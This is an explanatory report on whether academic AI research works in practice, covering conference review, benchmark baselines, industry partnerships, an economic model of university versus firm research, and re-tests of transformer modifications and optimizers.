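# Does academic AI research work in practice, and what does industry involvement change?

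## How AI research is funded, published and put to use

Academic research in artificial intelligence (AI) is the work that professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students do at universities and public institutes on methods for tasks such as recognising images, handling language and making predictions. Public grants pay for much of it. Other researchers judge it mainly by its papers, which in this field appear more often at annual conferences than in journals. Two of the largest conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Some of the methods in those papers end up in products, but others are never used beyond the paper. Researchers disagree about how often methods go unused and whether working with companies changes how likely that is.

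In an invented example, a university group wants to build a program that recognises disease in cassava, a root crop, from phone photographs of its leaves.

### From proposal to product

The professor who leads the group first applies to a public research funder for money. Other academics typically rate the proposal, and the funder's staff or a committee make the final choice. Because the work hasn't been done yet, they reward a new idea, a believable timetable and a good record, which consists largely of earlier papers. Funders commonly ask what good the work will do outside the university, but applicants can only promise benefits at this stage. If the proposal succeeds, most of the money pays a doctoral student's salary for a few years. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found public or non-profit funding for 51% of the papers at ten leading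 AI conferences in 2018–2022, and company funding for 10%.

The student now needs a result, usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. Suppose the cassava benchmark holds 10,000 photographs from one research station, and a plant pathologist has marked each leaf healthy or diseased. The student trains a model on 8,000 of them, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers match the pathologist's, and keeps the other 2,000 as a test. The new model labels 94% of the test photographs correctly. The state of the art, or best previously reported score, was 93%.

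A score of 94% is hard to interpret without a comparison. If 60% of the leaves are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" scores 60% without examining any pictures. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparisons that a new method needs. One is an ablation, in which researchers remove a component of the method to see whether it was helping. Others test whether a simpler kind of model does just as well, and whether the method beats existing models of similar complexity. The existing or simpler method used for comparison is called a baseline.

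The size of a reported gain depends heavily on how well the baseline has been set up. Most methods have settings that somebody must choose, such as how large a correction the model makes after each mistake in training, and tuning is the search for good ones. If the student tries two hundred settings for the new model and leaves an older model at its defaults, the older one might score 89%, and the new method appears to gain five points. With equal tuning, the older model might reach 92%, which means that only two points of the gain came from the new method and three came from unequal tuning. The student and the supervisor decide which baselines to run and how much to tune them, and more work on a baseline is likely to shrink their own result.

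The next step is to publish a paper. Under NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, full papers were due on 6 May and authors heard back on 24 September. About three reviewers read each submission, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs their reviews. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, a notice to area chairs, says that this judgment "largely determines our program" and gives an important missing baseline as an example of a critical concern. A careful reviewer may therefore make the cassava group report the 92%, but nobody at this stage takes more photographs of cassava to check the results.

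In explaining its 2027 submission policies, ICLR names two criteria for reviewers, correctness (whether convincing evidence supports the main claims) and significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). The organisers call correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance entirely subjective. Reviewers do not have time for that much work. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a proper review, and even at that length, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 takes some 184,000 hours of expert time. Two hours is enough to read a paper closely but, for most papers, far too little to rerun the experiments.

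Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, only about half of one committee's accepted papers also got past the other in each experiment. Acceptance is therefore a noisy measure even of the qualities reviewers try to assess, and usefulness to a farmer is at most part of one of those qualities. NeurIPS does make some room for other kinds of contribution. In April 2026, it announced that authors could label that year's submissions "Use-Inspired" or "Negative Results" (NeurIPS, 2026).

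Acceptance matters for the student's career. ICLR's organisers say that peer review helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, because the true impact of research often shows only years later and institutions need some signal before then. Citations come later and bring further credit. Citation impact, or how often later papers cite a paper, measures attention from researchers, not use by anyone else. The cassava paper can therefore help its authors get a job and a second grant before any farmer has opened the app.

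Competition for conference places has grown very quickly. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, according to figures collected by Arbuzov and colleagues. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, just under a quarter. ICLR's fact sheet shows that submissions rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, of which 5,357, or 27%, were accepted. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the 2026 papers, and the acceptance rate was 39% among the 13,763 that ICLR (2026) counted as reaching a decision. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports 40,458 papers under review for ICLR 2027, up from 18,791 the year before.

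Much of this growth comes from the field itself expanding. ICLR's organisers add that AI systems now let people with little knowledge of an area produce "paper-shaped objects" whose claims they cannot check. For 2027, the organisers capped every author at 20 submissions, and limited authors who had never published at a major conference to one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors.

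Once the paper is out, its authors usually decide whether to release the code, and perhaps the photographs and the trained model too. Released code lets other people rerun the experiment and build on it, which tends to bring citations. But it takes the student weeks to tidy the code and answer strangers' questions, and few hiring committees ask about that work. Conferences have tried to make separate room for checking results, and NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* site lists a Call for Reproducibility beside the call for ordinary papers.

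The research may or may not lead to a product. The university's technology transfer office, which handles patents and licences, might license the method to a seed company, or the student might start a firm. Often there is no contract, and engineers at a company rebuild the idea from the paper, or the student graduates and takes the know-how to a job there. In each case, the people who make decisions about the product had no part in reviewing the paper. A product manager cares whether the program runs on a cheap phone with no signal, and might well prefer the 92% baseline to a 94% model that needs a server. Most of the remaining work, such as collecting more photographs, designing screens and fixing faults, will never be published.

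Engineers and funders sometimes describe this distance with technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA originally devised for space hardware. It runs from 1, where researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked successfully in real operation. A benchmark result belongs in the lower half. Deployment, meaning regular use of a system for its intended purpose outside research, is at the top. The scale measures a technology's maturity, so a system can move up it without anyone comparing it to something simpler.

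### Four tests of whether a method works

People who say that a method "works in practice" can mean quite different things by it, and a good deal of the disagreement about academic AI research comes from mixing them up. Four tests keep them apart:

1. Other people can repeat the result.
2. The method beats a well-tuned baseline.
3. The gain holds on new data or at a larger scale.
4. The method improves an outcome when people use it.

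Repetition, the least demanding of these, means that another team gets about the same score using the same data and method, and ideally the same code. Training usually involves chance, for instance in the random numbers a model starts from, so the team should run the training several times and check how much the scores vary. If they vary by two points between runs, a one-point improvement may be luck.

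The baseline test checks whether the new idea caused the reported improvement. A perfectly repeatable result can still fail this test, because rerunning the experiment repeats the comparison with the same weak baseline.

A published gain transfers if it reappears in a setting other than the one where researchers first reported it, such as on new data or at a larger scale. For a model that makes predictions about patients or crops, researchers usually check this through external validation, which means testing the model on people, places or times other than those used to build it. Scale matters more for general methods. A trick that improves a small language model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, for example because the larger model learns from its extra data what the trick provided.

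Researchers need an impact assessment to find out whether using a model improves decisions, results or costs. This normally compares people who have the system with similar people who do not. Deployment shows that somebody outside the research group thought the system worth having, but it is not proof of better outcomes, since organisations buy things that turn out not to help.

The cassava model can pass the repetition and baseline tests and still fail the other two. Suppose a second laboratory downloads the code, trains the model five times and gets between 93.7% and 94.2%. It then tunes the older method properly and gets 92%. Both results support the paper's claim. But technicians at the research station had photographed the healthy plots in the morning and the diseased plots late in the afternoon, and the new model, which is more flexible than the older one, had partly learned to recognise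 the warm afternoon light. The benchmark could not reveal this because its 2,000 test photographs came from the same station and had the same difference in light. On 1,000 photographs taken at all hours on farms in another region, the new model scores 70%, below the older method's 74%.

Meanwhile an agricultural advice service gave the app to 200 farmers and left another 200 without it. The app made no difference to harvests, even on farms where it labelled every leaf correctly. By the time the disease shows in a photograph, the farmer can see it too. The remedy is to pull up the plant and buy clean cuttings, so a better model would not have helped these farmers, who lacked the money for cuttings.

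Passing a later test does not always require passing the earlier ones. The plain 92% model could have failed as a research paper because it offered nothing new, and still have helped farmers in a place where clean cuttings were free. A paper can also fail as a product and yet contain an idea that another group later uses well. Evidence about one test should not replace evidence about another, but it often does, because the tests near the top of the list are cheap and the ones near the bottom are slow and expensive.

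### What companies bring

That difference in cost is one reason to expect industry involvement to matter. Industry involvement here means company funding, company co-authors, joint appointments, and the use of company data or computing power in academic research. Gnewuch and Ruas write that the large technology companies have big datasets, computing power and highly skilled staff. Companies also have problems that somebody will pay to solve, and customers who can try a solution. The main arrangements are shown below, with the cassava group as the example.

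| Form | What it supplies | For the cassava group |
|---|---|---|
| Gift or fellowship | Money, usually with a loose say over the topic | A second doctoral student |
| Research contract | Money and a problem of the company's choosing | A seed firm pays for work on one disease it cares about |
| Data sharing | Data that a university could not collect | Two million customer photographs, under a confidentiality agreement |
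| Computing credits or hardware | Computing power | Training a model fifty times larger |
| Co-authorship | Staff time, often with data and computing attached | A company engineer runs half the experiments |
| Joint appointment or internship | A salary and a view of real problems | The professor spends one day a week at the firm |
| Trial inside a product | Users | The firm's app shows the model's answers to some customers |

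Comparing the table with the four tests suggests that a partner could help most by providing fresh data and users. A university group can repeat a result and tune a baseline by itself if the model is small enough, but it will struggle to find two million fresh photographs, or a few thousand users, without a partner that already has them. The partnership can also make results harder to repeat, because the confidentiality agreement that gives the cassava group access to the photographs prevents anyone else from using them.

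Some industry involvement reaches researchers who have no industry partner. Companies help to fund conferences, for example. In September 2026 ICLR (2026) offered its authors a week of free access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the company's Gemini models to comment on a draft's experiments, technical correctness and clarity before submission. Only the authors see the comments. Google gives many researchers a small amount of computing power and access to a capable model, and the resulting papers need not have a Google co-author.

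Comparing papers with and without company backing is difficult because companies and research groups choose each other. A seed firm looking for a partner will probably approach a group that already has good results, and a strong group is better able to turn down a bad contract. If the firm's partners later produce more useful work than other groups, part of the gap may be a selection effect, meaning that the groups already differed before the partnership began.

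## What theory predicts about publication rewards and company direction

The cassava student has a month left before the conference deadline. More tuning might add half a point to the benchmark score. Visiting farms would show what farmers need, but reviewers would give little credit for it. Economists would expect the student to keep tuning, because when rewards depend on the measurable part of a job, people put less effort into the parts that are hard to measure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom.

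### The charge that papers have lost touch with use

The best-known argument that this has happened in machine learning is Kiri Wagstaff's *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012). Wagstaff, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's main conferences. Of the 148 with experiments, 34 used only synthetic data and the UCI archive, a public collection of standard datasets. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in the context of the field its data came from. Researchers had competed for years to classify the irises and mushrooms in the archive's datasets, apparently with no effect on botany or mycology.

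Wagstaff also objected to averaging a method's accuracy over many datasets, because this hides how much the accuracy needed varies by task. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%. Most of the work that makes a method useful also falls outside what conferences publish. It starts with finding a problem worth solving and deciding what data to collect, and ends with explaining the results to experts and persuading people to use the system. Reviewers mostly gave credit for the work in between, such as a new algorithm or a theoretical analysis.

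Wagstaff wanted researchers to measure money saved, lives preserved or effort reduced wherever they could, and at least to report what a gain in accuracy would mean to the people with the problem. Wagstaff also suggested that outside experts publish short comments alongside new methods, and set six "Impact Challenges", including saving a life through a diagnosis or intervention that a system recommended, saving $100 million through better decisions, and raising one country's Human Development Index by 10%. A system could meet these challenges without a record score, as long as it performed well enough for the task.

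The survey covers only how authors wrote their papers, so it cannot show what became of the methods. Critics at the time thought Wagstaff had overlooked a good deal of success. Open Thoughts' *Machine Learning already matters* (2012), a blog post, suggested that people stop noticing machine learning once it works, and that a system recommending HIV drugs had already met the life-saving challenge. In *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012), Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher who worked on biological applications, compared the field to engine design. Engineers test an engine's power on a rig even though the test doesn't show how a family car will drive, and nobody blames an engine laboratory for not producing finished cars. On this view, a benchmark is a rough but informative test, and demand for a method shows whether the method is any good.

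Benchmarks have sometimes worked this way. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how researchers tried designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, then scaled up the promising ones to the much larger ImageNet, which supported improvements for nearly a decade. This is evidence that gains can transfer from one benchmark to another, but it doesn't show whether they helped anyone outside research.

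*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), which Wagstaff co-authored, judged that many of the 2012 criticisms still held. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that overvaluing better scores discourages researchers from re-testing existing methods and trying speculative ideas. If so, publication rewards discourage curiosity-driven research as well as useful research. In software engineering, a researcher quoted in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) blames an excessive focus on novelty for an aversion to work on scale and applicability.

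It may be hard for either authors or reviewers to fix this alone. In a mathematical model by Liu and colleagues, authors choose between work designed for acceptance and more exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgments based on surface signs of quality. If enough reviewers judge quickly, exploratory work is no longer worthwhile for authors. The reviewing load in turn becomes too heavy for careful checking once enough authors write for acceptance. Under some conditions, the community can settle into either exploratory work with careful review or acceptance-oriented work with quick review. AI tools that make papers easier to produce push it towards the second, worse pattern. The model's numbers are illustrative, and it does not forecast what any particular conference will do.

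### Who should choose the direction

Wagstaff complains about what academics choose to work on. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) ask when academics should make that choice. In their model, university scientists decide for themselves how to pursue an idea, while a firm's owner can overrule its scientists.

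An initial idea, I₀, has to get through *k* stages to become a product worth *V*. If it fails at any stage, it earns nothing. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative one that may be more enjoyable or prestigious but doesn't move the idea forward. The scientist learns which approach is more appealing only after studying the idea, and with probability α it is the practical one. Having to take the less appealing approach costs the scientist the equivalent of *z* in money.

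University scientists always do what they prefer, so they accept *R*, the pay they could get in another profession. Firms insist on the practical approach, which a scientist will dislike with probability 1 − α, and they have to pay extra for that:

wₐ = R (university)

wₚ = R + (1 − α)z (firm)

At the last stage, a firm with one scientist can expect pV − wₚ. A university can expect αpV − wₐ, because its scientist takes the practical approach only some of the time. The firm does better when

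pV − wₚ > αpV − wₐ

Moving the wages to one side gives (1 − α)pV > wₚ − wₐ. The wage gap is (1 − α)z, so the condition simplifies to

pV > z

The α disappears because direction matters only when the scientist would rather do something else. In that case, direction gives the firm a probability *p* of earning *V*, at a cost of *z*.

Success at an earlier stage earns only the chance to continue. If Πᵢ is the expected payoff at stage *i* under whichever arrangement is better, stage *i* belongs in a firm when

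pΠᵢ₊₁ > z

Πᵢ₊₁ is smaller at earlier stages because more things can still go wrong and more wages remain to be paid, while *z* stays the same. Universities should therefore handle the early stages and firms the late ones. Aghion and colleagues show that this order holds even if the probability of success varies from stage to stage.

In an invented example with three stages, V is $3.4 million, p and α are both one half, R is $100,000 and z is $300,000. A university scientist costs $100,000 and a firm's scientist $250,000.

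| Stage | Value of success | p × value | Firm's expected payoff | University's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (late) | $3,400,000 | $1,700,000 | $1,450,000 | $750,000 |
| 2 | $1,450,000 | $725,000 | $475,000 | $262,500 |
| 1 (early) | $475,000 | $237,500 | −$12,500 | $18,750 |

At stage 3 the extra wages are tiny compared with the prize, and the firm's payoff is almost double the university's. At stage 1 success is worth only $475,000, and half of that is less than *z*, so the firm would lose money, while the university can still make a small gain. The result depends on the size of the prize. If V were $4 million, a firm would be the better choice at all three stages.

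The example also needs a large pay gap. Aghion and colleagues cite the economist Scott Stern's study of job offers to new biology PhDs, which put the gap at roughly 20–30% of salary. In their model, a university can afford a stage that no firm could only if αz is greater than R. With a pay gap of 25%, α must be above 0.8, meaning academics would have to choose the practical approach unprompted more than four times in five. Aghion and colleagues reply that the observed gap is too low because it leaves out scientists who wouldn't join a firm at any salary, and that firms also have to pay supervisors.

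If firms acquire ideas too early, fewer people may work on them. In one of the paper's examples, an idea goes through eight stages to become a product, and several scientists can work on each stage. The best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and gives the idea a 7.8% chance of becoming a product. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the firm hires only about two scientists for the second. However, this comparison favors universities because it assumes that academics are paid nothing and that universities can put unlimited researchers on a stage.

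### What happens to the side projects

So far the alternative approach has been a waste of time. In a second version of the model, it has a probability pᵣ of producing a breakthrough that opens up γ new lines of research. These lines start so far from a product that no firm would fund them. If each is worth Π*ₒ when a university starts it, the condition for moving a stage into a firm becomes

pΠᵢ₊₁ > z + pᵣγΠ*ₒ

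A firm that takes over keeps its scientists on the practical approach, so the side projects never happen. How serious this loss is depends on how many new lines of research those projects would have started. In the three-stage example, a new line identical to the original is worth $18,750 at the start, and each side project would have to produce about 23 such lines, on average, to justify keeping stage 2 in a university. The case for protecting variety is strongest in fields where one discovery can lead to dozens of others.

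Real firms are less strict than the basic model assumes. 3M and Google, for example, have let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. Aghion and colleagues extend the model to cover managers who don't always know enough to give orders. These managers put more effort into learning what to order as a product gets closer, so scientists lose freedom in the later stages, and a firm that allows freedom early on cannot promise to keep allowing it.

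Real academics are also less free. The paper considers small rewards for choosing the practical approach, which can help when scientists only mildly dislike it, but it leaves open whether rewards for citations would help or encourage fads. Wagstaff's complaint amounts to saying that publication rewards lower α. If they cut it from 50% to 40% at stage 1 of the example and changed nothing else, the university's expected gain of $18,750 would become a loss of $5,000. No firm would want to take on the stage either, so work on the idea would stop.

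In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (2010), Aghion, Dewatripont and three new co-authors looked for signs of the model's effects in genetics. They studied two methods of engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Knock-out. DuPont initially used its Cre-lox patent to restrict academic researchers, then loosened the terms under a late-1990s agreement with the US National Institutes of Health. The Knock-out patent never restricted academics, so they used it as a comparison. After the agreement, annual public-sector publications building on Cre-lox mice rose by 47%, and the increase came from papers with keywords that were new to that line of work. Company patenting on both kinds of mice rose sharply and then fell, while academic publications stayed high.

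This fits the model but is an indirect test of it, because the agreement changed who could use a research tool, whereas the model is about who tells scientists what to do. Some of the difference also comes from counting patents for companies and papers for universities, since companies have less reason to publish.

### Research that seeks both understanding and use

An older argument for leaving academics alone is that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's scientific work during the Second World War, made this argument in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report on peacetime funding. Bush held that basic research is done without thought of practical ends, yet determines how fast technology advances. The physicist Niels Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he worked out the structure of the atom, but his findings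 later had major practical effects. Choosing projects by their likely impact, as Wagstaff recommends, might have excluded Bohr's.

The political scientist Donald Stokes thought Bush had merged two separate questions. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes took Louis Pasteur as the model of a scientist who wanted to understand nature and solve practical problems at once. Pasteur founded much of microbiology while working on spoiled milk and wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. On a single scale from basic to applied research he would have to appear at both ends, so Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, used two dimensions:

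| | Not aimed at use | Aimed at use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Left unnamed | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Pasteur's quadrant is the top right, and companies can work there too. Irving Langmuir studied the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric and other firms, which led to both a Nobel Prize and valuable patents for General Electric. His work fits poorly with the model of Aghion and colleagues, which assumes that the practical approach and the one that opens new fields are different.

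In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for AI. Fourier Neural Operators, a method first developed for equations of fluid flow, later proved useful for climate data and for predicting the properties of materials. Working on a real problem can also reveal that a fashionable method is unnecessary. In many tasks with satellite data, random forests, an older and simpler technique, beat highly regarded image models. They write that reviewers often dismiss such work as too simple or too narrow, or ask for tests on familiar benchmarks that don't fit the problem. Their examples show that applied work can advance general methods, but not how often it does. ICML has since listed "application-driven machine learning" among its topics for 2026, while still asking for research of significant interest to the machine learning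 community.

Bush's defence covers less of academic AI than it might seem. A paper that raises a benchmark score by one point, without explaining why the method works or who needs it, belongs in the unnamed quadrant. Its author follows reviewers' preferences more than curiosity. Lawrence could still answer that someone may want the engine later.

### What the data could show

Wagstaff's argument and the economic model both predict that most papers will not lead to anything people use, so a low rate of use cannot distinguish between them. In the three-stage example, only one idea in sixteen reaches the market even when every stage is in the right place. If publication rewards are the cause, there should be more specific signs, such as weak baselines, or methods that work on new data but go unused because nobody who had the problem was involved.

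Theory predicts that company direction helps most at late stages. Company-led projects should reach deployment more often than university projects at the same stage, but the difference should shrink or reverse for early ideas. Comparing projects at the same stage avoids a selection effect, since firms in the model take on ideas that have already survived several rounds.

Research should become less varied if companies direct its early stages, but not if they only fund it. A gift that leaves the cassava professor free to choose topics shouldn't narrow the group's work, while a contract to study one disease should. If gifts and contracts had the same effect, something other than formal control would have to explain it, perhaps professors guessing what a donor would like.

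The model leaves out many of the arrangements that universities and AI companies make. It assumes that firms own an idea outright and keep it private, but real companies co-author papers with academics and publish the results. It also treats higher company pay as compensation for lost freedom, but AI companies may instead pay more because they are competing for people with scarce skills.

The model's largest omission for AI is computing power. Scientists' wages are its only research cost, yet some early-stage AI ideas can only be tested with a very large training run. Adding the same computing bill for the university and the firm would not change which of them does better, but any bill above $18,750 would make stage 1 of the example lose money at the university as well as at the firm. If computing cost the firm over $31,250 less than it cost the university, the firm would become the better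 choice even at stage 1, though it would need a larger prize to break even. Industry had already produced a majority of significant machine learning models by 2023, according to figures cited in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*. Cheaper computing could explain that lead, but so could very large expected profits, which also make it worthwhile for firms to start earlier.

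## Controlled re-tests of published methods

If publication rewards lead to weak baselines, other researchers should be able to show this by rerunning the comparisons. Several teams have done so for methods for improving language models, recommending products, analysing networks and speeding up physics calculations. They tested whether results could be repeated, whether they held up against stronger baselines and whether they transferred to other settings, but not whether the methods helped the people who used them.

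### How a re-test works

Rerunning the original code can repeat its mistakes along with its results. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from HuggingBench, a benchmark for systems that recommend AI models to users of an online model library. In a rerun, two of the recommenders matched all eight of their published scores to four decimal places, but the same tuning fault recurred. The settings files listed several values to try for the learning rate, the size of the corrections in training, but the tuning software never applied them, so every trial ran at the default.

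In a controlled re-test, researchers implement all the methods in one program, so that two versions differ only in the part under study. They train each version on the same data, with about the same amount of computing and the same training settings, such as the learning rate and how it falls during training. Then they score every version on the same tests.

Scores also vary by chance. In the HuggingBench audit, one recommender's score ranged from 0.121 to 0.128 over repeated runs of a single configuration. Re-testers therefore train the baseline several times from different random starting points, called seeds, and work out the standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically fall from their average. They can then express a new method's score as a z-score:

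z = (method's score − baseline's average) / standard deviation of the baseline

If a method makes no difference, its z-score should fall outside the range from −2 to +2 only about one time in twenty. With 19 such methods, the probability that at least one falls outside that range by chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. For 19 tests, 0.05 becomes about 0.0026, and the z-score a method needs rises from about 2 to about 3. But the correction also makes small, real improvements harder to detect.

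### Nineteen changes to the transformer

The transformer is the neural network design behind almost all current language models, and researchers have proposed many changes to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google investigated why so few of these changes had caught on. They rebuilt several dozen of them in one codebase. The standard model had 223 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and nearly every variant used the same settings. They tested the models on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

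Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. The helpful ones were mainly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, and ideas that came from the same codebase. The team also asked the creators of 12 techniques whether it had built them correctly. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it had.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar study at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, with newer changes and larger models. They tested 19 changes (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. The team scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge. One run took about 16 hours on eight AI chips.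 The team used three seeds each for the baseline and two of the changes, and one seed for each of the other changes.

The best result came from Softpick, a change to attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight to give each earlier word. In a standard transformer, every word gets some weight and the weights add up to one. Softpick subtracts the average weight from each of them and sets anything below zero to zero, so the model ignores the less relevant words completely. The baseline averaged 0.4829 over its three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.00208, and the Softpick run in the main comparison scored 0.4922:

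z = (0.4922 − 0.4829) / 0.00208 ≈ 4.5

A selection of the results shows how widely the changes differed:

| Change | What it does | Average score at 1.2 billion | z-score | Gap to baseline at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Ignores words with below-average weight | 0.4922 | +4.5 | +0.010 |
| HybridNorm | Moves some of the steps that rescale the model's internal numbers | 0.4896 | +3.2 | Training failed |
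| QK-Norm | Rescales the numbers that attention compares | 0.4882 | +2.5 | +0.014 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different activation function, a simple operation inside each layer | 0.4863 | +1.6 | +0.017 |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second channel between layers | 0.4626 | −9.8 | Training failed |
| AttnRes | Feeds each layer a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs | 0.4218 | −29.5 | −0.067 |
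| Sigmoid Attention | Weights each word separately, so the weights need not add up to one | 0.3217 | −77.7 | −0.180 |

Six of the 19 changes had z-scores above 2, six were below −2, and the other seven were not clearly different from the baseline. After the Bonferroni correction, two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant, as did five of the harmful changes. Zhao and colleagues then trained HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters with three seeds, and each run broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Softpick was the only change to pass at both sizes.

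The evidence for these two successes is weaker than their z-scores suggest. The z-scores are calculated as if 0.00208 were the true spread, but it is only a rough estimate from three runs. Welch's t-test, which accounts for this, gives a p-value of 0.0053 for three Softpick runs against three baseline runs. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change has no effect. Softpick's p-value is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. HybridNorm had only one run at this size, and a t-test would give it a p-value of roughly 0.11. Softpick's gain is still probably real, since its worst run beat the baseline's best, but it is less than one percentage point.

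Zhao and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether the order of the training data changed from seed to seed. If it stayed the same, the three runs leave out one source of chance variation.

The conclusion that most changes "do not transfer" is also stronger than the data support. Runs varied so much that a change needed a gain of about 0.6 percentage points to pass the corrected threshold, so the test would have missed smaller improvements. The team also tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, two did much worse, and three broke down in training. The best was QK-Norm + GeGLU, whose result had been inconclusive at the smaller size. The baseline at 3 billion parameters was run only once and may have scored low by chance. But if runs vary about as much at this size as at 1.2 billion, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large,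 and several of these changes do help a little.

Some of the failures are weak evidence against the original methods. Zhao and colleagues built a reduced version of HyperConnections because the full version did not fit easily into their program, and they simplified Selective Attention for a similar reason. Softmax-Cap limits extreme values that arise mainly in long texts, and it almost never took effect because the models read only 1,024 tokens at a time. The gains originally reported for HyperConnections and AttnRes were in far larger models of a different type.

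The study gives a good reason to look beyond validation loss, the usual measure of progress in training. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, but its average accuracy on the 12 tests was 16 percentage points lower. A paper that reported only the loss could have made this change look nearly harmless.

### Tuning each method separately

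Both transformer studies tested nearly every change with settings that suited a standard transformer, so some changes might have done better with settings tuned for them. Narang and colleagues argued that a useful improvement should work across a reasonable range of settings. Zhao and colleagues argued that tuning each method would bring back the unequal effort that a re-test is supposed to remove.

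Narang and colleagues tried tuning once, on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Before tuning, its loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the standard model after the same amount of training. Only two of 25 further configurations improved on the first attempt. The best reached 2.27, which closed more than half of the gap but was still worse than the standard model.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Most developers of large language models use an optimizer called AdamW. Papers on newer optimizers had typically claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but few developers had switched. The Stanford team compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 520 million parameters, then tested the most promising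 on models of up to 1.2 billion. They argue that using the same settings for every optimizer is unfair, so they tuned each one separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly reduced the loss, and continued until no change helped. This would have taken too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted those settings from the smaller models.

The team measured speed by the amount of training data an optimizer needed:

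speed-up = data AdamW needs to reach a given loss / data the new optimizer needs to reach it

No optimizer achieved more than a 1.4-fold saving in data over AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best saving was about 1.1-fold. Even this small advantage may disappear in practice, because the fastest optimizers do more arithmetic at each step. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept the extra computation below 10%, but an increase close to that limit would cancel most of a 1.1-fold saving. The advantage also made no visible difference to the models' abilities. On ten benchmarks, the largest AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the one trained with Muon, a leading alternative, averaged 67.0%.

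Much of the gap between the published claims and these results came from poor tuning of AdamW. Several papers had copied its settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became almost twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A rival that looked twice as fast as the untuned version might therefore have been no faster than the tuned one. The paper on an optimizer called Soap was one of the few to tune AdamW separately. It had claimed a speed-up of 1.4, which was the closest of the published claims to what the re-test found.

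Unequal tuning can also happen by accident. The Sophia paper reported that its optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW, whose learning rate had been tuned for the comparison. But the training software did not fully shuffle the data, and AdamW worked best under those conditions with a much lower learning rate than it needs on fully shuffled data. When the data was properly shuffled, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

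Testing two methods with the same settings can be unfair to either one. Lion, another optimizer, works best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1, so a re-test that fixed weight decay at 0.1 would underrate Lion. Fixed settings are a poorer guide to how well a method could perform, but they may still be the more realistic test for a company deciding whether to add a change to an existing system, since the company may not want to tune everything again.

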